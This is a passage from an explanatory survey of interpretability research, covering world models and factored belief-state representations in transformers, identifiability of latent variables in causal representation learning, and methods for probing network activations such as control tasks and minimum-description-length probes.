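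In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. It seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for forces.

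None of this contradicts Richens and colleagues. They prove in their second theorem that short-sighted goals require no world model, and choosing a legal next turn is such a goal. A network that could reliably carry out long chains of instructions anywhere in the city would have to encode the map. Accuracy on the training task is therefore weak evidence about a network's world model unless the task includes long and varied goals. Championship games also cover fewer kinds of position than synthetic ones, which may let a network predict them well with a less complete model of the rules.

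### Belief states

If a network has a world model, the next question is whether that model comes in parts. To test this, researchers train networks on artificial data from processes they designed, because they need to know exactly what a perfect predictor would keep track of.

One such process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step it moves between them at random and emits a 0, 1 or 2, which gives a clue to its current state. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state. The best they can do is assign a probability to each one, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. It contains everything in the past symbols that helps to predict future ones. If $\eta$ is the belief state written as a row of numbers, the observer updates it after seeing the symbol $x$ by

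$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from one state to another while emitting $x$. The $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In one version of Mess3, an observer who starts with no information and sees a 0 assigns the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After a second 0, these become about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13.

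The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal pattern. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in the residual stream of small transformers that had learned to predict such processes from their symbols alone. They recovered it with a linear map from the activations.

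Now suppose that two such processes run side by side. There are nine combinations of hidden states, so an observer could keep nine probabilities, which vary in eight dimensions. This is the joint representation. Alternatively, the observer could keep three probabilities for each process, which vary in only four dimensions. This is the factored representation, and it loses nothing as long as the two hidden states are independent given the symbols seen so far. In general, for $N$ factors with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ latent dimensions each,

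$$\text{joint: } \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} d_i\Big) - 1, \qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - 1).$$

The joint form grows exponentially with the number of factors and the factored form only in proportion to it.

### Five hidden factors

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form networks use. They ran five processes in parallel: three copies of Mess3, with three symbols each, and two copies of another process, with four symbols each. They then replaced each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations of symbols with a single token. A start-of-sequence token brought the vocabulary to 433. Nothing about token 347, for example, shows that it stands for five symbols, so the network could learn the factors only from patterns in the sequences.

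Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional latent space, so a joint representation would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and a factored one in $5 \times 2 = 10$. Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sequences of eight tokens and counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. By this measure the joint form would need about 135 dimensions, since many of its 242 vary little, and the factored form would need 10. The count started at around 100 before training and settled at 11. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, but networks with 480 dimensions also ended up close to the factored form.

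A low count does not show that each factor has a place of its own. Shai and colleagues therefore generated sequences in which only one factor's symbols varied while the other four stayed fixed, and found the directions in which the activations varied most. Repeating this for each factor gave five candidate subspaces. They measured the overlap between two subspaces $A$ and $B$ by

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{1}{d_{\min}} \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\min}} \cos^2 \theta_i,$$

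where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two, taken in matched pairs of directions. The result is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Training sharply reduced the overlap for all ten pairs of factors, but only in each factor's first two directions. That is what the theory predicts, since each factor needs only two.

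They also found that the five subspaces' dimensions sum to 14, while the subspaces together span 12 dimensions, so the separation is close but not exact. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overlap measure, because the dimensions can add up perfectly even when the subspaces are far from perpendicular. For example, two lines at a narrow angle still span a plane.

The division was already present in the vectors that the network looks up for each token, before any layer had processed them. These vectors varied mainly in about 12 dimensions. A symbol with three possible values takes two dimensions to describe and a symbol with four takes three, so describing three of the first kind and two of the second separately takes $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$.

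The factors don't have to be completely independent. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, and each one's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. An observer who sees the tokens knows those symbols, so beliefs about the factors remain independent and the factored form still loses no information. The networks again used about 10 dimensions. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, gave less clear results. A small one matched the factored prediction, but one twice as wide used about 16 dimensions.

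### When factoring costs accuracy

In these experiments the factored form was smaller and just as accurate, so no other form had an advantage. To separate size from accuracy, Shai and colleagues added noise. They replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and a noisy token carries no information about any of the five factors. If a token is unreliable about one factor, it is therefore unreliable about all of them. This makes the observer's beliefs about the factors correlated, and a factored representation loses those correlations.

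At every noise level, even with half of the tokens random, the networks first shrank to using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later. With up to 5% noise they barely moved from the factored form, and with 20% they stayed close to it even though doing so made their predictions slightly worse. With the heaviest noise they used many more dimensions, but still far fewer than the joint form would need.

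Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, a claim they call the factored world hypothesis. The evidence also fits a more modest explanation. Training tends to pick up the strongest patterns in the data first, and here those are the five separate processes. The networks stopped using the factored form when the gain from doing so was large enough. Under either explanation, a network trained for a limited time on slightly correlated factors is likely to represent them separately.

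### Agents that affect each other

Many parts of the world affect one another, as two people do in a conversation. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied sequences produced by pairs of simple agents, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. They proved that an observer who sees both agents' actions and starts with separate beliefs about them will keep those beliefs separate. The belief about one of the agents must also include that agent's latest action, because the other agent has yet to respond to it.

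They also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be written as two agents interacting in this way, so dividing a process into agents means little unless it makes the process simpler to describe. For example, one of their pairs has an agent with three hidden states and another with two hidden states and two possible actions. The joint form takes $3 \times 2 \times 2 - 1 = 11$ dimensions, and the factored form takes $(3 - 1) + (2 \times 2 - 1) = 5$.

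The number of dimensions that factoring saves grows quickly as agents are added. In a version of the game of telephone in which agents pass symbols around a ring, three agents need at most 24 dimensions in factored form and 728 in joint form. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions transformers used at the 95% threshold was within one of the factored prediction. The joint form would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

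Ehrlich and colleagues then tested whether the networks use these beliefs. They replaced a network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would produce, while leaving its belief about the other agent unchanged. This edit is like an interchange intervention, except that they calculated the inserted value from theory. In the main experiment, it closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the prediction an ideal observer would make from the mixed pair of beliefs. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned a general rule connecting beliefs to predictions rather than just recalling familiar cases.

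However, they made the edit after the last layer, when only a normalisation step and the final matrix remained. The result shows that the output depends on the separate beliefs, but not that earlier layers use them to update one another. The method also failed in pairs that included one particular two-state process. In the worst case, the edited prediction was further from the target than the unedited one. They have no explanation for this yet.

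Their results also show why a good linear fit has to be compared with the fit before training. In one setup, a linear map from an untrained network's activations accounted for at least 83% of the variation in both agents' beliefs ($R^2 \geq 0.83$). Training raised this to at least 99.8%. As with the carry, the input determines the beliefs, and even random weights preserve much of an input only eight tokens long. Even after training, the directions that best predicted a belief were sometimes the wrong ones to edit. Ehrlich and colleagues got the intervention to work only by fitting a map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations.

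Hiding information from an observer can make its beliefs about the world harder to divide into parts. In another experiment, an ideal observer who saw both agents' actions needed 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its beliefs. An observer who saw only one agent's actions needed 22, because uncertainty about the missing actions makes the two sets of beliefs depend on each other. Trained networks followed the same pattern, averaging 16 dimensions with full information and 27 or 28 with partial information. Text records only a small part of what happens in the world, so the best beliefs a language model could form from a piece of text may not divide into nearly independent parts, even if the world does.

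### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is much less hopeful. It compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by computing a colour for each point. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The other learned to copy the finished picture by ordinary training. The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but differed internally. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

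They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, several times in unrelated pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately interfere with each other. They hypothesise that large models may have the same defect, and that it may limit how well these models generalise and learn new things.

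Shai and colleagues present their own results as a reason for optimism, but a difference between the two sets of experiments could explain both outcomes. The network that copied the skull was trained on only one picture. The mouth never moved independently of the eyes, so nothing in the training data favoured a separate variable for it. In the sequences made from five processes, the factors varied independently across an enormous number of examples. If this difference explains the results, networks should separate the factors that vary independently in their data and may mix the others together. The skull experiment still shows that a network can produce perfect outputs even when its internal representations are badly organised.

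### From small networks to large ones

Shai and colleagues expect frontier models to be under extreme pressure to factor, because a joint representation of everything in their training data would never fit. Arithmetic supports the claim that it wouldn't fit. A residual stream with 10,000 dimensions can hold a full joint representation of only eight factors with three states each, since $3^8$ is 6,561 and $3^9$ is 19,683, but it can hold 5,000 such factors in factored form. A model that tracks more than a handful of factors must therefore use a representation with fewer dimensions than the full joint one.

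But factoring into perpendicular subspaces is only one way for a network to use fewer resources. It could also keep the correlations that matter most and drop the others, or store many variables along overlapping directions. Ehrlich and colleagues note that counts based on variation can't detect variables stored the second way, so a low count in a large model would be hard to interpret.

The bigger obstacle is that nobody has a list of the true factors behind ordinary text. In the experiments, the researchers knew the hidden processes, so they could calculate in advance which subspaces to look for. Ehrlich and colleagues consider finding beliefs without that knowledge the essential next step. They also leave open which factoring a transformer would learn when a process has several, as the noisy line does.

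## When data determine the variables behind them

When nobody knows the process behind some data, as with text or photographs, several sets of latent variables may explain the data equally well. The latent variables are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them, up to a specified ambiguity. Identifiability depends on what could be determined from unlimited data, so a larger sample or a better algorithm can't make unidentifiable variables identifiable.

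*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a statistical model identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. In its counterexample, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses will reveal the mean.

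### Grades of ambiguity

Suppose latents $z$ produce observations $x$ through an unknown mixing function, $x = f(z)$. For any invertible function $m$,

$$x = f\big(m^{-1}(m(z))\big),$$

so the variables $m(z)$, with a suitably changed mixing function, explain the data just as well. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call the functions $m$ that the assumptions still allow the indeterminacy set. The smaller this set is, the more the data reveal.

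Imagine a room where one loudspeaker plays speech and two others play the left and right channels of some music, while microphones record mixtures of all three. An analyst might recover the signals

- up to any invertible function, so that the recovered variables together contain all the information but may scramble it in any way;
- up to a linear mixture, so that each recovered variable is a weighted sum of the three signals;
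- up to blocks, so that one variable carries the speech and two carry the music, though those two may scramble the channels;
- up to order and scale, so that each variable follows one signal, at an unknown volume and in an unknown order.

With nonlinear mixing, "scale" usually means that each variable may also be stretched unevenly by its own invertible function. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe recovery up to blocks as weaker than this but often more realistic. How we can safely label the variables depends on the grade of recovery. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, calling one latent "speech" and another "music" is unstable if an equally good solution blends the two.

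### A cloud that looks the same from every angle

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density,

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many samples is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating by 45° gives $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If $z_1$ is speech and $z_2$ is music, $u_1$ is an equal blend of both, yet nothing in the recordings favours one pair over the other. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Apart from their means, two Gaussian recordings have only two variances and one covariance to measure, but a two-by-two mixing matrix has four entries. The missing number is the angle of rotation.

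Real sounds are not Gaussian, and this breaks the symmetry. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the samples fill a square. After a 45° rotation the square stands on one corner, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are no longer independent, because when $u_1$ is near its maximum, $u_2$ must be close to 0. Sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings. When the mixing is linear, these are the original signals, up to order, sign and scale.

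### Why independence is not enough

This method fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. For example, an adult's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they are a valid pair of independent latents for data on height and weight. But we could also start from weight and take the height percentile among people of the same weight, or start from the sum of height and weight. We can then rescale each variable to have any distribution, so assumptions about their distributions don't help us choose between these pairs.

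For the noisy line with a biased sender, only one factoring gave independent variables. But four states can be factored into a pair of two-valued variables in only three ways, while a continuous range can be divided in infinitely many ways.

Machine learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each variable corresponds to one factor of variation, such as an object's colour or size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only the observations therefore can't distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones.

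They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. They conclude that the task requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is hopeless in practice, and they ask researchers to state those assumptions openly.

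### What removes the ambiguity

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover latent variables and the causal relations among them. Most of its theorems require either an added restriction on the model or richer data.

**Labels and contexts.** Suppose the recordings come from several times of day, and the loudness of the speech and of the music varies between them. Let $q_i(z_i)$ be the statistic of latent $i$ whose weight $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ changes with the context $\tau$. The mixing function stretches space in the same way in every context, so its effect on the density cancels when we compare two contexts:

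$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(z_i) + c_\tau,$$

where $c_\tau$ is a constant. Each context therefore supplies one linear equation. With more contexts than latents, and enough variety among them, the equations fix the statistics $q_i(z_i)$ up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can then separate. In the simplest models $q_i$ is the square, so this recovers the size of each latent but not its sign.

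**Change over time.** Stretches of a recording can serve as contexts if the signals' statistics differ between them. Even if the statistics stay constant, each signal's present value may depend on its past values. The speech now must then be independent of the music now, a second ago and two seconds ago, which adds many constraints that Darmois's construction doesn't meet. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that, under technical conditions, these constraints determine the latents up to their order and an increasing or decreasing rescaling of each.

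**Interventions.** Even when the latents are known exactly, their causal order can be undetermined, because $p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ and $p(z_2)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)$ are the same distribution. Moran and Aragam cite a proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with linear mixing, recovering the causal graph in general requires at least one intervention on each latent. Interventions that cut each latent off from its causes are enough. Buchholz and colleagues extended this to nonlinear mixing of Gaussian latents that affect each other linearly, and also recovered the latents up to order and scale. Interventions that alter a latent without cutting it off from its causes show only which latents are upstream of which, unless the graph is sparse.

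**Sparsity.** If each latent affects only some of the observations, a rotation that mixes the latents would usually spread their effects and break the pattern. One version requires each latent to have at least two "anchor" observations that depend on it alone, such as two genes that respond to only one biological process. Under some further conditions, this makes it possible to recover the latents up to order and scale without labels or interventions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity for layered concepts, where "bicycle" constrains how wheels, frame and handlebars fit together. It applies similar constraints to text-to-image models and uses the extracted concepts to steer the images. This shows that the concepts affect the generated images, but not that real images come from such a hierarchy.

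Discrete latents leave less ambiguity than continuous ones. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, proved that binary latents with sparse links to the observations can be identified without interventions, up to their order, except at a negligible set of parameter values. They argue that the value of a continuous latent has no stable meaning, since rescaling could turn 0.7 into 7. Any threshold for "high" would have to be rescaled too.

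All of these results depend on knowing how the data arose. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) notes that the classical conditions generally fail when the model of the data is as flexible as a pretrained language model, so the researcher has to choose a useful factorization from the many that fit. Even a unique answer may be hard to interpret. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in data. Its components are well defined but often don't correspond to anything people have a name for.

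### What training on labels can recover

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask what a network trained to classify its inputs will learn about the latents behind them. The inputs are an invertible function of $n$ latents $z$, so they lose no information. The true label probabilities are the softmax of the scores $W^* z$, where the softmax is the formula that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The network maps an input to $m$ activations $h(z)$, and a final matrix $U$ maps these to the network's scores. The results depend on $n'$, the number of independent combinations of latents that affect the label (the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting the average score).

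Their first theorem covers networks with enough dimensions, $m \ge n'$. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, then

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0.$$

The part of the representation that affects the output, $Az$, is linear in the latents, while the remainder, $\nu(z)$, can be anything. The proof is that at the lowest loss, the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so the log of the ratio between any two labels' probabilities must match too. The true log-ratio is linear in $z$ and the network's is linear in $h(z)$, so the part of $h(z)$ that affects the output must be linear in $z$.

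Much of this linearity comes from the premise. $Az$ depends on the latents only through the true scores, $W^* z$. A network that gives the right probabilities through a linear readout must encode those scores linearly, whatever variables produce them. The substantive assumption is that the scores are linear in the variables we would call the true latents.

In the second theorem, the network has too few dimensions, $m < n'$, and the best representation is generically nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction. If a linear representation were best, it would map some non-zero combinations of latents to zero, and the network would give every label the same probability for these combinations. They show that this could be optimal only if the network did the same for every input, but then another linear representation would do better.

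The third theorem gives conditions under which each neuron encodes exactly one latent. The label comes first and the latents depend on it, each following an exponential distribution given the label. The network has exactly as many neurons as there are latents, and both latents and activations are never negative. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, training selects the one with the least energy, defined as the average squared activation. The total variation within classes is fixed, so the network can't reduce its energy by shrinking all its activations. Mixing latents therefore raises the energy per unit of variance. For example, if two independent latents each have mean 1 and variance 1, a neuron that encodes one of them has an energy of 2 per unit of variance. A neuron that encodes their sum has an energy of 6 and a variance of 2, or 3 per unit.

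The fourth theorem allows more latents than dimensions. The latents now cause the label, which depends on them only through $n'$ measurements $A^* z$. At most $k$ latents are active at once, and the matrix $A^*$ satisfies a spark condition, meaning that it never maps a non-zero vector with $2k$ or fewer non-zero entries to zero. A network with $m \ge n'$ then learns a matrix $A$ with the same property, so two different sets of $k$ active latents can't produce the same activation. For example, suppose three latents point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) must come from the third if only one latent is ever active, but it could also come from the first two if two can be active at once.

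This doesn't conflict with the second theorem, where "too few" means fewer dimensions than the label requires, not fewer than the number of latents. But the uniqueness result assumes that $A$ is known. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find such directions in real networks, must also learn the directions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they learn the right ones.

### How the theorems fared in tests

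In Zhou and Klindt's simulations with five latents and 100 classes, networks recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear mixture in every setting. In the main comparison, each neuron matched a single latent only when both latents and activations were non-negative, and training was slow. Three of ten runs reached a correlation of 0.90 between neurons and latents within a million updates, but all ten did with a moderate penalty on large weights. With that penalty, even networks whose activations could be negative averaged 0.97. The sign of the latents mattered much more than the sign of the activations. Flipping the latents' sign 10% of the time reduced the correlation to 0.77, and flipping it half of the time reduced it to 0.05.

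For a task with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and the difference disappeared at eight, as the first two theorems predict. In another test, networks compressed 16 sparse latents into eight dimensions. A sparse decoder trained with access to the true latents recovered them almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder recovered about half of their variation. Dictionary learning, which had to find the directions without access to the latents, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time and did clearly worse with two or three.

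Nobody knows the true latents of real images or text, so the tests on real systems were indirect. If two systems recover the same latents, an interpretable neuron in one should have a close counterpart in the other. Zhou and Klindt found this tendency in all 12 comparisons among four image networks and, more weakly, among three small language models. In the comparison between two macaques' neurons, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. Networks trained on similar data could also share interpretable neurons for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

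### Do language models meet the premises?

A language model is a classifier with one class for each token, so the theorems could in principle apply to it. Text, however, is not an invertible function of the ideas behind it. "Great, another meeting" may be sincere or sarcastic. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, therefore assume discrete concepts that the text reveals almost completely. Under several further conditions, they prove that an ideal next-token predictor's final representation of a text $x$ is approximately

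$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where each $c_i$ is one joint setting of all the concepts. Tests on simulated data and three families of language models were consistent with this. But 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million joint settings, and a representation has at most tens of thousands of entries. $A$ must therefore compress the list heavily, and in general nobody could work back from the representation to the probability of each setting.

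The theorems also assume that training reaches the optimum. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by comparing networks with each other. It proves that if two next-token predictors give exactly the same probabilities for every text, their final representations are linear functions of each other, once we discard the parts that don't affect the output. This result requires no assumption about latents. However, separately trained models never agree exactly, and the theorem doesn't limit how far their representations can differ when their predictions are only close.

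The dimension count is also uncertain. A model's vocabulary usually contains more tokens than its residual stream has entries, so the true next-token probabilities may need more dimensions than the model has. In that case the second theorem, which predicts distortion, would apply instead of the first. Zhou and Klindt think the biggest gap is whether real data come from a sparse set of true latents at all. They say this may be a philosophical question that no data can settle.

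### The data's latents and the network's variables

Even if a language model met every premise, the theorems would describe only the last representation before the output. Earlier layers could compute that representation in many ways. The evolved and trained skull networks produced nearly the same picture with very different internal organisation, and the theorems do not rule that out. The remainder $\nu(z)$ may also contain information that a probe can read but that does not affect the output.

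Knowing the variables behind the data doesn't determine which variables a network computes with. In two-digit addition, the data's latent variables are the digits, which are directly visible, so there are none left to identify. But a network could still add by carrying the one or by adding angles on circles. In the second method, position on a circle of period 5 is one of the network's variables, though it isn't needed to explain how the sums were generated.

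Researchers can also apply identifiability theory to the activations themselves, treating them as the data and asking which latents would explain how they vary. Moran and Aragam note that the sparse dictionaries used for this have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, while most of the theory assumes fewer latents than dimensions. A proof that covered this case would show that the activations determine the variables that best describe them, but some of those variables might have no effect on what the network does next.

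## Probes: what can be read from a network's activations

Identifiability theory studies which variables can be determined from the data. A researcher using a probe instead chooses a variable in advance, such as the carry, and tests whether its value can be read from a network's activations. Probing requires labelled examples but no theory of how the data arose, and it takes little enough computation to repeat at every layer of a large model.

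### A probe for the carry

Suppose we want to look for the carry in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. We run the model on a few thousand sums and save one activation $h$ from each, for instance the residual stream vector at the equals sign after the tenth layer. We label each activation with the true carry and set some of the sums aside for testing. On the rest, we fit a list of weights $w$, one for each entry of $h$, and a constant $b$, so that

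$$P(C = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for sums that carry and close to 0 for the others. Finally, we count how often the probe is right on the test sums. It predicts a carry whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, so $w$ is a direction in the space of activations and $b$ sets the threshold along it. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one row of weights per value, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

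The score means little without a comparison. Always answering "no carry" is right 55% of the time. A probe that reads only the first number's ones digit, $a$, can reach 75%, because the chance of a carry is $a/10$. A flexible probe could also score 100% by memorising an answer for each pair of ones digits. There are only 100 pairs, so after a random split nearly every pair in the test set also appears in the training set. Testing the probe on pairs withheld from training would show whether it had found a rule.

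### From a good score to a representation

Getting from "a probe predicts the carry" to "the network represents the carry" takes several steps:

1. The probe predicts the carry on new sums, so the activations contain information about it.
2. The network worked the carry out, and did not just pass on the digits for the probe to add.
3. The probe responds to the carry and not to something that usually accompanies it.
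4. The network uses this information to produce its answer.

The test score supports only the first step, and the ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond would pass that too.

Even a linear probe can do the addition itself. If an activation stores the ones digits $a$ and $d$ along separate directions, the probe can compute $a + d - 9.5$, which is positive exactly when the sum carries. The probe can therefore score perfectly even if the network has only copied the digits.

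The last digit of the answer is a better test of whether the network has combined the digits. Among the ten pairs of ones digits whose sum ends in 2, each digit appears once in first place and once in second place, and the same is true of the ten pairs whose sum ends in 3. Any weighted sum of separately stored digits therefore has the same average over both groups, so no linear probe can separate the groups. If a linear probe can read the last digit at some layer, the network must already have combined the two ones digits.

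### Information and ease of access

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that much of the debate about probes rests on a confusion. They define the information that an activation $R$ contains about a property $T$ as

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ measures our uncertainty about $T$ in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $R$. Because the network computes $R$ from the input, $R$ cannot contain more information about $T$ than the input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, it contains exactly as much. A sum determines its carry, which is worth 0.99 bits when the digits are random. Every layer that keeps the sums distinct therefore contains 0.99 bits about the carry, whether or not anyone has trained the network.

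Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network. They also reject the common preference for simple probes, since any probe gives a lower estimate of the information and the best probe gives the closest one. But they accept that some activations make a property easier to extract than others, and they urge researchers to define this ease properly. (A similar dispute has arisen over how flexible an alignment map may be.)

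Xu and colleagues had proposed one definition in the same year, called usable information. It counts only what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H(T) - \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\big].$$

Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can grow as a network computes. If a layer stores the two ones digits separately, linear probes cannot extract any information about the last digit of the answer. Once a later layer has computed that digit and given each value its own direction, they can extract all 3.3 bits. The increase measures computation done by the network rather than the probe. However, it depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, and later layers may not read activations the way linear probes do.

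### Random labels and short codes

Another way to find out how much the probe contributes is to train it on labels that the network cannot have learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

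A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real labels (97.2%) but reduced accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%. Accuracy and selectivity can also favour different layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

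Pimentel and colleagues object that there is no reason to penalise memorising words, because it is part of knowing a language. The random labels also remove ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task. A random label depends only on the word's identity, which the activations usually contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

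Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The paper scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The real probes beat the controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

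Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring effort directly. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With $K$ possible labels and batches that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

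$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after batch $i$. If the activations display the property plainly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later batches cost very little.

Voita and Titov also used a second kind of code, whose length includes the bits needed to encode the probe's own weights. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the codes took 85 and 470 kilobits, respectively. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the random labels still took more kilobits to encode (267 against 163). Code length ranked the two tasks the same way for all ten probe designs they tried, while accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight.

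### Untrained networks and plain text

Random labels test only the probe, so researchers also compare a trained network with an untrained one to test whether training put the property there. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes for parts of speech still scored 95.7% on the randomized network, compared with 97.8% on the trained one. The difference in code length was clearer, with 273 kilobits for the randomized network and 209 for the trained one. The word vectors alone took 483 kilobits, so even random layers helped by mixing in information about neighbouring words.

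A further comparison leaves the network out altogether. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well simple features of the input predict the property, and calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. If the probe scores $s$, the share of the available range that it recovers is

$$U = \frac{s - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

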